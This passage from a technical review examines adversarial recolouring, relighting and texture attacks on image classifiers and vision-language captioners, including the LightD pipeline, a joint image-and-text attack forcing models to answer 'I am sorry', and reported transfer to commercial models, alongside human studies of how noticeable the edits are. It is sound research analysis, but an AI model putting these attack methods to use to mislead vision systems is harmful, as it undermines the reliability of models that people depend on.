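Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do report averages in *Light as Deception*, though not for cAdv or tAdv. They adapted six attacks on classifiers to work on captioners. Three change colour: the HSV-shift attack (which they call SemanticAdv), ColorFool and AdvCF, a colour-filter attack by the makers of ACE. The other three change lighting or contrast. ALA adjusts lightness, EdgeFool exaggerates detail, and Jadena combines exposure changes with added noise.

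Yang and colleagues attacked CLIPCap, BLIP and BLIP2, captioners from 2021 to 2023 that build on networks trained on many image-text pairs. They randomly selected 1,000 photographs from each of the test sets of MSCOCO, Flickr8K and Flickr30K.

An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label changes, but a caption may change in wording without becoming wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore had each attack maximise a score, which in simplified notation is

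$$J = \mathrm{CE}(I', T) + \cos\big(h(I'),\, h(I)\big)$$

$I$ is the original photograph, $I'$ the altered one and $T$ the correct caption. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the captioner's loss, which is high when the captioner gives the correct caption a low probability. $h$ is the image encoder of CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The cosine is 1 when the lists for $I$ and $I'$ point in the same direction, so the second term raises the score of altered pictures that keep their content. All these attacks are untargeted, since any departure from the correct caption raises the score.

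The second term is a weak constraint. If an alteration lowers the cosine from 0.95 to 0.65, a rise of just over 0.3 in the captioner's loss outweighs that drop, and the loss has no upper limit. How natural the result looks therefore depends mostly on the restrictions built into each attack, such as ColorFool's rules for skin and sky.

Yang and colleagues also designed an attack of their own, LightD, which resembles cAdv in that it leaves a pretrained network unchanged and searches for misleading inputs to it. The network is IC-Light, a diffusion model that relights a photograph to match a second image. LightD works as follows:

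1. The language model GPT-4o looks at the photograph and proposes two colours and a direction for the light.
2. A small program draws a lighting image that fades from the first colour to the second in that direction.
3. IC-Light relights the photograph accordingly.
4. The attack adjusts the two colours, and then the individual pixels of the lighting image, using the gradient of $J$.

In the last step, the program resizes the lighting image to five sizes and adds up the gradients, so that the attack does not depend on one exact pattern of pixels. On BLIP2, five copies worked better than one, and seven gave little further improvement.

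Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a combination of light that would "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggested dark colours such as black. This is a weakness of the design, because if the light hides an object from people too, a caption that omits the object is not an error. They did not test whether people could still describe the relit photographs. Randomly chosen colours also gave nearly the same results as those GPT-4o recommended.

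### What the caption scores measure

Yang and colleagues assessed the damage by comparing the captions with human-written ones on five standard measures. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two captions share, and ROUGE is a related measure of overlap. METEOR aligns the words of the two captions and takes their meaning into account. CIDEr compares word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across captions, and its values can exceed 1. SPICE breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations and checks how many match.

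The choice of measure affects how serious an attack seems. If the human caption is "a man riding a wave" and the captioner writes "a dog riding a wave", the single-word overlap is four out of five, or 0.8, although the caption gets the main subject wrong. A one-word attack like that of Bhattad and colleagues could therefore succeed completely and hardly lower BLEU. SPICE would register a wrong object, and CIDEr would penalise the error more than a change to a common phrase such as "on a".

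A lower score can also overstate the damage. If the HSV-shift attack turns a red bus blue and the captioner writes "a blue bus", every measure counts "blue" as a mismatch with the human captions, which describe the original picture.

Yang and colleagues assessed naturalness with NIQE, a score calculated without comparing the picture with the original. Lower scores are meant to indicate better quality. The table gives CIDEr and NIQE for the MSCOCO photographs.

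| Attack | CIDEr, CLIPCap | CIDEr, BLIP | CIDEr, BLIP2 | NIQE, CLIPCap | NIQE, BLIP | NIQE, BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.094 | 1.355 | 1.330 | 9.530 | 5.788 | 9.516 |
| HSV-shift | 0.463 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 9.479 | 5.672 | 9.308 |
| ColorFool | 0.590 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 9.679 | 5.830 | 9.711 |
| AdvCF | 0.390 | 0.886 | 0.850 | 9.793 | 5.822 | 9.885 |
| ALA | 0.839 | 1.251 | 1.178 | 9.811 | 5.793 | 9.651 |
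| EdgeFool | 0.200 | 0.619 | 0.899 | 20.003 | 8.314 | 11.974 |
| Jadena | 0.582 | 1.021 | 0.927 | 20.394 | 9.913 | 19.819 |
| LightD | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 8.650 | 9.783 | 8.352 |

The three colour attacks lowered CIDEr by 46% to 64% on CLIPCap and by 26% to 38% on BLIP and BLIP2. The proportional losses were larger on the two Flickr collections. Mentions of colour can explain only part of these losses. On CLIPCap, for instance, the HSV-shift attack cut SPICE from 0.198 to 0.106, and colour is only one of several kinds of detail that SPICE measures. ALA had the least effect on all three captioners.

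LightD's advantage over the other attacks depends on the captioner, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it clearly outperforms them. On BLIP, it damaged the captions much more than the others did. On BLIP2, its CIDEr of 0.811 was close to the 0.835 of the HSV-shift attack, which adjusts only two numbers. On CLIPCap, EdgeFool did slightly more damage by the same measure. Little of LightD's strength comes from its choice of coloured light. When Yang and colleagues adjusted only the lighting parameters, CIDEr on BLIP2 fell from 1.330 to 1.136. It fell to 0.868 when they adjusted only the pixels of the lighting image, which gives the attack far more freedom.

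The NIQE values are a poor measure of whether the colours look natural. The HSV-shift attack scored better than the untouched photographs in all nine combinations of captioner and collection, although it can turn a face green. NIQE in its usual form uses only brightness, which would explain why it doesn't penalise this. The untouched MSCOCO photographs also score 5.788 in the BLIP tests and about 9.5 in the other two. Since a picture's quality doesn't depend on which model describes it, the difference presumably comes from how each test resized or processed the pictures, and only values within a column are comparable. In the BLIP column, LightD's pictures score much worse than the originals, at 9.783 against 5.788. NIQE does detect the harsh artefacts of EdgeFool and Jadena, so it is of some use for measuring sharpness and noise.

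Yang and colleagues also asked BLIP and BLIP2 questions about the photographs. BLIP answered 86.5% of the MSCOCO questions correctly on untouched photographs, 61.2% after the HSV-shift attack, 68.8% after ColorFool and 58.3% after LightD. Colour words are a problem here too, because recolouring changes the correct answer to a question such as "What colour is the bus?". The figures would be easier to interpret if Yang and colleagues had reported such questions separately.

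### A different meaning of "texture"

In May 2026, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, presented what they call a texture-constrained attack. Unlike tAdv, it does not take the texture of another photograph. It is a norm-bounded attack that adds the same faint pattern to every picture and limits the scale of the pattern's details. Their formula for the perturbation is

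$$\delta_v = \sum_{k} s_k\, \mathcal{W}^{-1}\big(W_k \odot \mathcal{W}(v)\big)$$

The wavelet transform $\mathcal{W}$ separates the picture $v$ into components of different sizes, from fine grain to broad shapes. The mask $W_k$ keeps the components of one size, $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ turns them back into a picture, and $s_k$ sets their weight. This formula would give each picture a different perturbation. In the experiments, the attack instead starts from a 64-by-64-pixel patch and tiles it across the image, which fits better with a pattern meant for every picture. Fang and colleagues give the limit on each pixel's change as 8 steps out of 255 in one place and 16 in another. Both limits are far below the largest changes made by the usual version of tAdv, which average about 50 steps.

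The attack also changes the user's text, by shifting the numbers that represent its words in the model. It estimates the changes to picture and text from repeated queries to the model and optimises them together. Fang and colleagues tested it on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, four models that take both images and text, and tried to make each one answer "I am sorry" whatever the picture showed. They measured how similar in meaning the answer was to that phrase. On captioning with MSCOCO photographs, the similarity was 0.40 to 0.43 without the attack and 0.80 to 0.90 with it. Because ordinary captions already scored at least 0.40, these figures should not be read as success rates.

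Texture does not seem to be the main reason for these results. Fang and colleagues also ran two older attacks that change only the image, one with a texture constraint and one without. The attack without the constraint scored higher in captioning on all four models, for example 0.845 against 0.815 on LLaVA. The scale of the pattern did affect their own attack, where similarity ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across four settings. But the text contributed about as much as the image. On LLaVA with computer-generated pictures, the full attack scored 0.896 in captioning, against 0.752 without the text change and 0.741 without the image change.

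Fang and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made against LLaVA on three commercial models, and report success rates of 41.3% on Gemini 2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models have since been superseded. It is unclear how this test handled the text change, because users of a commercial service can type words but cannot directly change the model's internal representation of them.

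### Recent multimodal models

Other tests from 2026 show that multimodal models still misdescribe altered pictures, but these tests use conventional perturbations. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) changes each pixel by at most 4 or 8 steps out of 255. In one example, the altered picture of a baseball player about to hit the ball is described as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changes only 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioner divides the image, and reports that the captioner then produces the attacker's chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time.

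The most informative comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks comes from Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They attacked four open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, through the image encoder alone. The encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers for the language model and contains 1.6% to 18% of the parameters, depending on the model. The untargeted attack changes the picture to move this list away from the original picture's list, while the targeted attack moves it towards the list for a second picture, chosen at random. A separate language model judged whether two descriptions had the same content, which avoids the trouble with counting shared words.

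With changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value, about 13 steps out of 255, the untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. The targeted attack succeeded in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision but only 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision, where a limit four times as large did not help. Spoiling a description is evidently much easier than forcing a chosen one, at least for an attack that ignores the language model. The drops in CIDEr that Yang and colleagues measured are therefore not evidence that recolouring could make BLIP2 produce a chosen caption.

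None of these tests recolours a photograph or gives it the texture of another, and a brief search found no 2026 tests that do. The latest captioner with published results for colour attacks is therefore BLIP2, from 2023. The method of Zini and colleagues would make a newer test fairly simple. Their loss needs only the image encoder, so an attacker could lower the loss by adjusting cAdv's colour hints instead of the pixels.

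## What must stay the same in the image, and do people notice the change?

Whether a model has made an error on an altered picture depends on what people would say the picture shows. Papers on unrestricted attacks often merge two conditions. Semantic preservation means that people give the altered picture the same label as the original. Imperceptibility means that people do not judge the picture to be modified. The photograph that a classifier labelled "tench" meets the first condition because anyone can still see a car, but the bright blue road would make most people suspect an edit. Conversely, if an attack turns a picture of a lemon into a flawless picture of an orange, nobody suspects an edit, but the correct label has changed, so a classifier that answers "orange" is right.

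The condition an attacker must meet depends on the situation. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues describe a seller who wants to get a photograph of a banned knife past an online marketplace's filter. Buyers must recognise the exact model, but the seller would lose little if the picture looked edited. Someone who wears an adversarial pattern on a T-shirt has to worry more about how it looks, because a strange-looking shirt attracts comments.

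### A definition with three conditions

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues found that earlier work described unrestricted adversarial examples only informally, and they proposed a definition that researchers can test. It assumes that the original photograph $x$ has exactly one correct label, that the victim model $f$ gets this label right, and that no norm limits the change from $x$ to the altered picture $x'$. The altered picture must then meet three conditions:

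1. Semantic preservation: $h(x') = h(x)$
2. Attack success: $f(x') \neq h(x')$
3. Imperceptibility: $|\bar{r}' - \bar{r}| \le \Delta$

Here $h$ is the label people most often give a picture. $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{r}'$ are the average ratings of how modified the original and altered pictures look, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two averages that counts as negligible.

Without the assumption about labels, an unchanged photograph that the model already misclassified would count as a successful attack. Fazlija and colleagues also show an ImageNet photograph that contains both a cradle and a teddy bear, so changing the model's answer from one to the other would not be an error.

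Semantic preservation in this sense allows a picture to become harder to name. If nine people out of ten call the original an umbrella and six out of ten say the same of the altered version, the condition still holds. Imperceptibility concerns average ratings, so it allows some altered pictures to look plainly wrong. Suppose every original is rated +1, while nine altered pictures out of ten are rated +1 and the tenth is rated −1. The altered pictures then average 0.8, which is within a tolerance of 0.2.

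Altered pictures are compared with the collection the photographs came from, not with an ideal of photorealism. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small and badly lit, and an altered picture may share those flaws.

This definition is stricter than common usage. The 2021 ImageNet contest, for example, allowed visible changes. If changes must be imperceptible, a recoloured photograph that people recognise as edited is not an unrestricted adversarial example, even if the classifier mislabels it. The first two conditions are enough to judge whether the classifier made an error.

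### When colour is part of the content

Recolouring attacks rely on the assumption that an object's colour is not part of what it is. That is reasonable for umbrellas, but for some other objects it depends on the task. A ripe strawberry turned green may look unripe, which matters for sorting fruit but not for a classifier whose only label for it is "strawberry". Turning the lit lamp of a traffic light from red to green leaves ImageNet's label "traffic light" correct but changes what a driver should do, although people might disagree about what the altered picture means because the lamp's position would still indicate "stop". Captions often name colours too, so recolouring a bus can make "a red bus" incorrect.

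Some ImageNet labels include a colour. Fazlija and colleagues illustrate six attacks on a photograph from the class "green lizard". One of them, Natural Color Fool, gives a photograph the palette of other real scenes, and it left this one with a prominent, unrealistic red colouring. A zoologist might keep the label because it names a species, but someone choosing from a list of labels could reasonably hesitate.

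Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues ran a test that counted colour as content. Five annotators compared each attacked picture with the original and voted on whether the two showed the "same item". The instructions told them to accept extra or missing accessories but to answer "No" if a clear colour difference affected how they recognised the item. Natural Color Fool scored 0.186, where 1 means the annotators always saw the same item. DiffAttack and ACA, two attacks that work inside a diffusion model, scored 0.758 and 0.281. These low scores are for recognising a particular sneaker or toy, which its owner identifies partly by its colours. The annotators weren't asked to name the item's class, so the scores don't show that people would stop calling the sneaker a sneaker.

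### Choosing the real picture from a pair

In 2020, Bhattad and colleagues tested how realistic their attacked pictures looked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used the same 200 photographs and their attacked versions for each attack. Workers saw an attacked picture and an untouched one together for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to pick the realistic one. Each attack had 600 different pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair. Workers could complete up to five rounds, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. 598 workers completed at least one round.

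The preference score is the number of times workers chose an attacked picture as the real one, divided by the number of times it appeared. A score of 0.5 means that workers could not tell attacked and untouched pictures apart. The table lists the scores with the average $L_\infty$ size of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The "gradient steps" rows show a conventional attack that takes repeated small steps, in a normal version and in two versions that Bhattad and colleagues made deliberately large.

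| Attack | Average $L_\infty$ | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| Gradient steps, normal | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| Gradient steps, large | 0.210 | 0.355 |
| Gradient steps, very large | 0.347 | 0.332 |
| cAdv$_2$ | 0.489 | 0.437 |
| cAdv$_4$ | 0.448 | 0.473 |
| cAdv$_8$ | 0.425 | 0.476 |
| tAdv$^1_{250}$ | 0.198 | 0.433 |
| tAdv$^3_{1000}$ | 0.315 | 0.406 |

If workers recognised the attacked picture with certainty in some trials and guessed in the rest, a score of 0.473 would mean that they recognised about 5% of the cAdv$_4$ pictures, and 0.332 would mean that they recognised about 34% of those from the largest gradient-step attack. The texture attack was also harder to recognise than a conventional attack of similar size (0.433 against 0.355), so the form of a change matters to viewers as well as its size.

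The scores do not quite show that people cannot tell the difference. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, guessing would nearly always give a score within about 0.013 of 0.5 if the judgements were independent. They were not fully independent, because the same pictures and workers recur, but 0.473 still looks like slightly better detection than chance. Bhattad and colleagues also describe 0.476 and 0.433 as the averages for cAdv and tAdv, but their tables list these as the scores of the best variant of each.

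The results for single classes are weak evidence that recolouring suits some classes better than others. For cAdv$_4$, the preference was 0.65 for merganser ducks and 0.30 for photocopiers. The normal gradient-step attack, whose changes are almost invisible, had an even wider range, from 0.75 for mergansers to 0.27 for photocopiers. If each pair had shown the same photograph with and without an invisible change, workers would have had to guess, and every class would have scored about 0.5.

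Some pairs evidently showed two different photographs. Each attack had 600 unique pairs, but 200 photographs allow only 200 pairings of an attacked picture with its own original, and Bhattad and colleagues describe each trial as a random adversarial–benign pair. A worker might therefore have seen a recoloured duck beside an untouched photocopier and picked the duck because ducks look more like photographs. Bhattad and colleagues note that workers were biased towards some classes.

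A worker who chooses by subject contributes a score of about 0.5 on average whatever the attack has done, so the mixed pairs pull every result towards "indistinguishable". The large gradient-step attacks still scored badly, so some differences between attacks remained detectable. After allowing for the subject, the differences between classes are small. Compared with the average of the two nearly invisible attacks, cAdv$_4$ scored at most 0.065 lower (on mergansers) and at most 0.035 higher (on umbrellas). Those two attacks differ from each other by up to 0.12 on a single class, so gaps of this size are not reliable evidence that the class matters.

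### What realism costs

Giving cAdv more true colours as hints makes its pictures more convincing but weakens the attack. cAdv$_k$ takes its hints from the $k$ clusters in the picture with the most predictable colours. Bhattad and colleagues saved the attacked pictures as JPEG files at quality 75, which discards some detail, and then classified them again.

| Variant | Success after JPEG compression | Preference |
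|---|---|---|
| cAdv$_1$ | 52.3% | 0.427 |
| cAdv$_2$ | 46.6% | 0.437 |
| cAdv$_4$ | 42.6% | 0.473 |
| cAdv$_8$ | 38.2% | 0.476 |
| tAdv$^1_{250}$ | 32.9% | 0.433 |
| tAdv$^3_{250}$ | 36.3% | 0.425 |
| tAdv$^1_{1000}$ | 31.5% | 0.412 |
| tAdv$^3_{1000}$ | 35.2% | 0.406 |

Without compression, every variant in the table fools the classifier at least 99% of the time, so the more realistic variants are weaker only when something disturbs the picture. Hints from more clusters leave less room for wrong colours, so the finished picture presumably stays closer to the original label and a smaller disturbance can restore that label.

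Moving from two clusters to four lowers success after compression by 4 percentage points and raises preference by 0.036. Moving from four to eight lowers success by slightly more but raises preference by only 0.003, which supports $k = 4$ as the standard setting. Transfer success against a different network, a ResNet-152, does not fall steadily as clusters are added, since it was highest at $k = 2$ rather than at $k = 1$.

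Running tAdv for three optimisation rounds instead of one raises success after compression by 3 to 4 points and lowers preference by less than 0.01. Raising the texture weight from 250 to 1,000 makes the pictures less convincing and slightly lowers success after compression.

### Rating one picture at a time

Fazlija and colleagues object that earlier human tests, including this one, lacked a calculation of how many participants they needed or adequate attention checks. Their study tested six attacks in separate experiments. They invited 599 people and could use the data from 346.

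Participants first had to read digits in five coloured-dot images, a standard test for colour-blindness. They then read an explanation of what a modified photograph can look like and had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these edits by hand so that participants would not learn the traits of a particular attack. Each participant then rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further pictures served as attention checks. A participant did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph.

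Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, so that an attack would have to go beyond small perturbations to succeed. They collected 2,966 photographs that each showed one ImageNet object, had no visible editing, and were classified correctly by the model with high confidence. All six attacks were untargeted, and people rated only the pictures that had fooled the model.

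Three of the attacks change colour and three use diffusion models. AdvPP, a diffusion attack that uses a single photograph, is the predecessor of the concept-based attack.

| Attack | Success against the model | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV-shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv$_4$ | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |
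| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |

cAdv pictures scored −1.674 on average, between "probably" and "definitely" modified. Natural Color Fool pictures looked about as suspicious to people but fooled the model three times as often. The much simpler HSV-shift attack looked less suspicious than either. Fazlija and colleagues describe the HSV-shift colours as subtly greyish and cAdv's as distinctive patches.

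Ratings of the untouched photographs also varied between experiments. Real pictures scored only 0.587 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.715 in the ACA experiment, and people spent over 8 seconds on each picture instead of about 6. Participants evidently grew more suspicious of every picture when the fakes were less obvious. The gap between the scores of real and altered pictures is therefore a better guide than the score of the altered pictures alone. By that measure, ACA does slightly better than the HSV-shift attack, although its altered pictures have a lower average score.

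Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with its imperceptibility. In their figures, however, the more successful attacks tend to produce pictures with lower ratings. The rank correlation between success and rating is about −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Six attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the direction fits the trade-off within cAdv, in which attacks that make more visible changes are harder to resist.

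The ranking also has a selection problem, because each attack is judged only on the photographs where it fooled the model. AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, and Natural Color Fool on about 2,700. A small change was presumably enough to fool the model on AdvPP's photographs, while Natural Color Fool's include many harder ones. A fair comparison would use only photographs on which every attack succeeded.

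The makeup of the participant group matters less. Participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, but the result did not reverse for any age group, sex or time of day. Stricter rules for excluding inattentive participants changed the averages by at most 0.04 points in the three colour experiments.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test cannot establish that an attack is imperceptible. It assumes that real and altered pictures have the same average rating, and measures how strong the evidence is against that assumption. With only five participants, a study might not detect a difference even when the attack is fairly obvious.

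Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. It supposes that the averages differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and treats the pictures as equivalent only if the data contradict this. Let $\hat{d}$ be the average rating of real photographs minus that of altered ones, and let $SE$ be its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would shift it. The procedure then makes two one-sided tests:

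$$t_L = \frac{\hat{d} + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat{d} - 0.2}{SE}$$

An attack passes if $t_L$ is far enough above zero and $t_U$ far enough below it for both p-values to be under 0.05. With a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05, $t_L$ is 5 and $t_U$ is −3, so the attack passes. With a gap of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.1, $t_U$ is only −0.5 and the attack fails. The difference would not be significant in an ordinary test either, so the study is too small to settle the question.

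Fazlija and colleagues set the margin by simulation, drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the three colour experiments. In the HSV-shift experiment, the average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 across these groups, up to about 0.19 from the full average of 0.921. The choice of participants alone could therefore produce a gap of roughly 0.2. The exact margin does not affect the outcome, because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times as large. In the real analysis, a statistical model also accounts for differences in how harshly people rate and how odd the photographs look.

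All six attacks failed, and the p-value of the upper test was 1.000 each time. In this test a large p-value indicates a difference, unlike in more familiar tests, where a small one does. It is the probability of a gap as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true gap were exactly 0.2. For cAdv the observed gap was 2.593, and nearly every sample from a population with a true gap of 0.2 would give a smaller value, so the probability is practically 1.

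A failed equivalence test does not by itself prove a difference. A p-value of 0.3, for example, would have been inconclusive. But a one-sided test can also be run in the opposite direction, which gives a p-value of one minus the original. If the true gap were 0.2, the probability of observing a gap of 2.593 or more would be practically zero. This is very strong evidence that people rated cAdv's pictures as more modified than real photographs by more than the 0.2 margin. The lower tests had tiny p-values ($1.9 \times 10^{-40}$ for cAdv), but they only rule out the possibility that altered pictures look more real than real ones.

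### Software as a judge

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues checked whether software could replace the participants. They adapted the participants' instructions for GPT-4o and asked it to rate each picture separately on the same scale, which would cost at most about $4.90 per attack. They also computed several automatic quality scores. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spread of neural network features in two collections of pictures, and lower is better. TOPIQ compares each altered picture with its original, and higher is better.

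| Attack | People | GPT-4o | Fréchet distance | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV-shift | −1.063 | −0.905 | 1,329 | 0.458 |
| cAdv$_4$ | −1.674 | −1.409 | 548 | 0.299 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.687 | −1.502 | 147 | 0.346 |
| DiffAttack | −1.386 | −1.510 | 696 | 0.391 |
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 0.498 | 1,865 | 0.359 |
| ACA | −1.155 | −0.628 | 793 | 0.278 |

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively and about 90% of the cAdv pictures negatively. It did much worse on two of the diffusion attacks, rating only 61.4% of the ACA pictures and 29.5% of the AdvPP pictures negatively. Its average rating for the AdvPP pictures was on the real side of the scale. GPT-4o can therefore expose a crude attack cheaply, but a good rating from it is not evidence that people would be fooled.

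Fréchet distance ranked Natural Color Fool's images best and AdvPP's worst, almost the opposite of the human ranking. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that such metrics do not reflect human perception, but the way the images were selected may be a simpler explanation. The distance used only images that had fooled the model, so Natural Color Fool's set covered nearly all the original photographs and AdvPP's only about 8%. A small, unrepresentative sample differs from the full collection even without any edits, and small samples tend to inflate this distance. The order of the six distances closely follows the attacks' success rates.

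TOPIQ doesn't have this problem because it scores one picture at a time. Fazlija and colleagues found that it matched human ratings most closely among 15 metrics that compare a picture with its original. But its correlation with those ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and it was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues found a similar conflict with the image encoder CLIP. Natural Color Fool scored highest of the attacks they compared on CLIP similarity to the original, at 0.873, although the annotators had given it by far the worst score for showing the same item. Colour apparently counts for less in CLIP's measure than it had to in the annotators' scoring. Natural Color Fool came last, however, on all seven of the study's quality scores that need no original. Automatic scores can therefore reflect strange colours, depending on what they are designed to measure. But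 the concept-based attack's pictures scored higher than the untouched photographs on two of the seven, so a high score can mean that a picture is attractive rather than unmodified.

None of these scores checks directly whether a colour suits the object. Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, point out that a blue apple can score much like a natural one if the metric considers only structure and the strength of the colours. Their own score first identifies the objects in a picture and then compares each pixel's colour with the usual colours of that kind of object, which they collected from ImageNet for 3,032 labels:

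$$\mathrm{CaCDD}(y) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{p \in \Omega} \Big( \ln\big(1 + D(p)\big) + \lambda\, H(p) \Big)$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pixels in picture $y$ with a known label. $D(p)$ is the squared distance between the colour of pixel $p$ and the usual colours for its label, in units of their normal spread. $H(p)$ runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the hue is wrong, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose apples have average CIELAB values of $a = 40$ and $b = 30$, with a spread of 10 in each. A pixel with values of 45 and 25 has $D = 0.5$ and contributes about 0.4 from the first term. A blue pixel with values of 0 and −40 has $D = 65$ and contributes about 4.2 from the first term, and its hue term is at its maximum.

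Nii and colleagues developed the score for work on discouraging people from colouring comics or old photographs without permission. They add small perturbations to greyscale pictures so that colourisation programs produce absurd colours. With one such program, the perturbations raised the average score from 1.26 to 3.05. The score would suit recolouring attacks too, but Nii and colleagues have not yet compared it with human judgements. It would also miss a red bus that turns blue, because both colours are normal for buses.

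### Why the two studies disagree

Both human studies tested cAdv with 50 hints and four clusters, but their results differ widely. As a rough comparison, if ratings followed a bell curve with the spread that Fazlija and colleagues report across all six experiments, a cAdv picture would look more real than a randomly chosen untouched photograph about 7% of the time. That corresponds to a preference score of about 0.07, compared with 0.473 in the earlier study.

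The victim model probably explains much of this. Bhattad and colleagues succeeded 99.8% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but cAdv succeeded only 30.8% of the time against the adversarially trained version. Since the search continues until the label changes, images made to attack a model that is harder to fool should end up with stronger colours. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this too, and add that the sample pictures in the original papers may have been a favourable selection. They also used photographs that the model classified with high confidence, which makes the attack harder still.

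To check whether the choice of model had driven their findings, they tested the same pictures on four models without adversarial training. How convincing an attack looked was almost unrelated to how many of these models it fooled. This does not settle whether the choice of model mattered, because the pictures were still made to fool the robust model. A direct test would be to have people rate cAdv pictures made against an ordinary ResNet-50.

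The task and the briefing matter too. Bhattad and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick the more realistic of two pictures, often of different subjects, and describe no training beforehand. The later participants had signed up for a study titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?". They had normal colour vision, had read that unnatural colouring counts as a modification, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by answering correctly. The later study is a good test of whether a careful viewer can find the change, but a weaker test of whether someone scrolling past the picture without suspecting anything would notice it.

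Viewing time probably explains less. The earlier workers saw each pair for three seconds, while the later participants had no such limit and took about six seconds per picture. But Fazlija and colleagues found that faster participants tended to do better, so people don't seem to have needed a long look to spot the changes.

Bhattad and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones and should need larger changes. If this had been the main difference, the later pictures would have looked more natural than theirs.

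Neither study measured whether people give the altered picture the same label. Participants judged which picture was real in one study and how modified a picture looked in the other. Fazlija and colleagues include semantic preservation in their definition, but their experiments test only imperceptibility. The label plausibly survives cAdv, because the attack keeps the lightness and therefore most outlines and shading. This is less certain for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the original. People found ACA's pictures less suspicious than DiffAttack's, but participants in the test by Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues accepted far fewer of ACA's pictures as showing the same item.

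A test of semantic preservation would be simple to add. Researchers could show one group of people the originals and another group the altered pictures, ask both to choose from the same list of labels, and count how often the most common label for an image differs between the groups.

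## What do these attacks show about how classifiers use colour and texture?

Bhattad and colleagues present cAdv and tAdv both as ways to fool classifiers and as evidence about how they work. They argue that colour must play a larger part in classification than they had thought if a blue road can change the label from "car" to "tench". They also conclude from tAdv that texture is crucial. Later experiments only partly support these conclusions, because colour changes can easily mislead a classifier that needs very little colour to recognise ordinary photographs.

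### Colours typical of the target class

The evidence about colour comes mostly from the weight-changing version of cAdv, which had no colour hints and often produced colours that are common in photographs of the target class. When the target was "golf cart", the attack tinted the whole picture green, and photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the blue road and general tint in the car picture made it resemble a tench in the sea.

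The classifier had probably learned a link between green and golf carts. The search follows the gradient, so a green result means that green raised the probability of "golf cart", at least for that photograph.

But the evidence is limited to a few examples. Bhattad and colleagues did not measure which colours are typical of each class, and the sea is a poor explanation for the colours linked to a freshwater fish. The colourisation network also learned to spread green and blue over large areas, such as lawns, skies and lakes, so it may produce them easily whatever the target class. A better test would compare the average $a$ and $b$ values of the attacked pictures with those of real photographs for many target classes.

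The colours were also less strongly linked to the target class in the standard version of cAdv. That version still produced the chosen label almost every time, so an attack evidently doesn't need colours strongly typical of the target class to succeed.

### Colour changes at equal lightness

Bhattad and colleagues also noticed that every version of cAdv produces patches of new colour with no change in lightness at their borders. Colour in photographs rarely changes without lightness, so they suggest that classifiers trained on ImageNet have probably never seen such patches, and that this may be why cAdv misleads them.

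This is a hypothesis, and the patches are weak evidence for it. cAdv keeps every pixel's lightness fixed, so any colour boundary it adds to an even surface must have the same lightness on both sides, whether or not that helps mislead the classifier. Equal lightness also isn't necessary for a colour attack to work, since the HSV-shift attack and Natural Color Fool can both change lightness and both fool classifiers.

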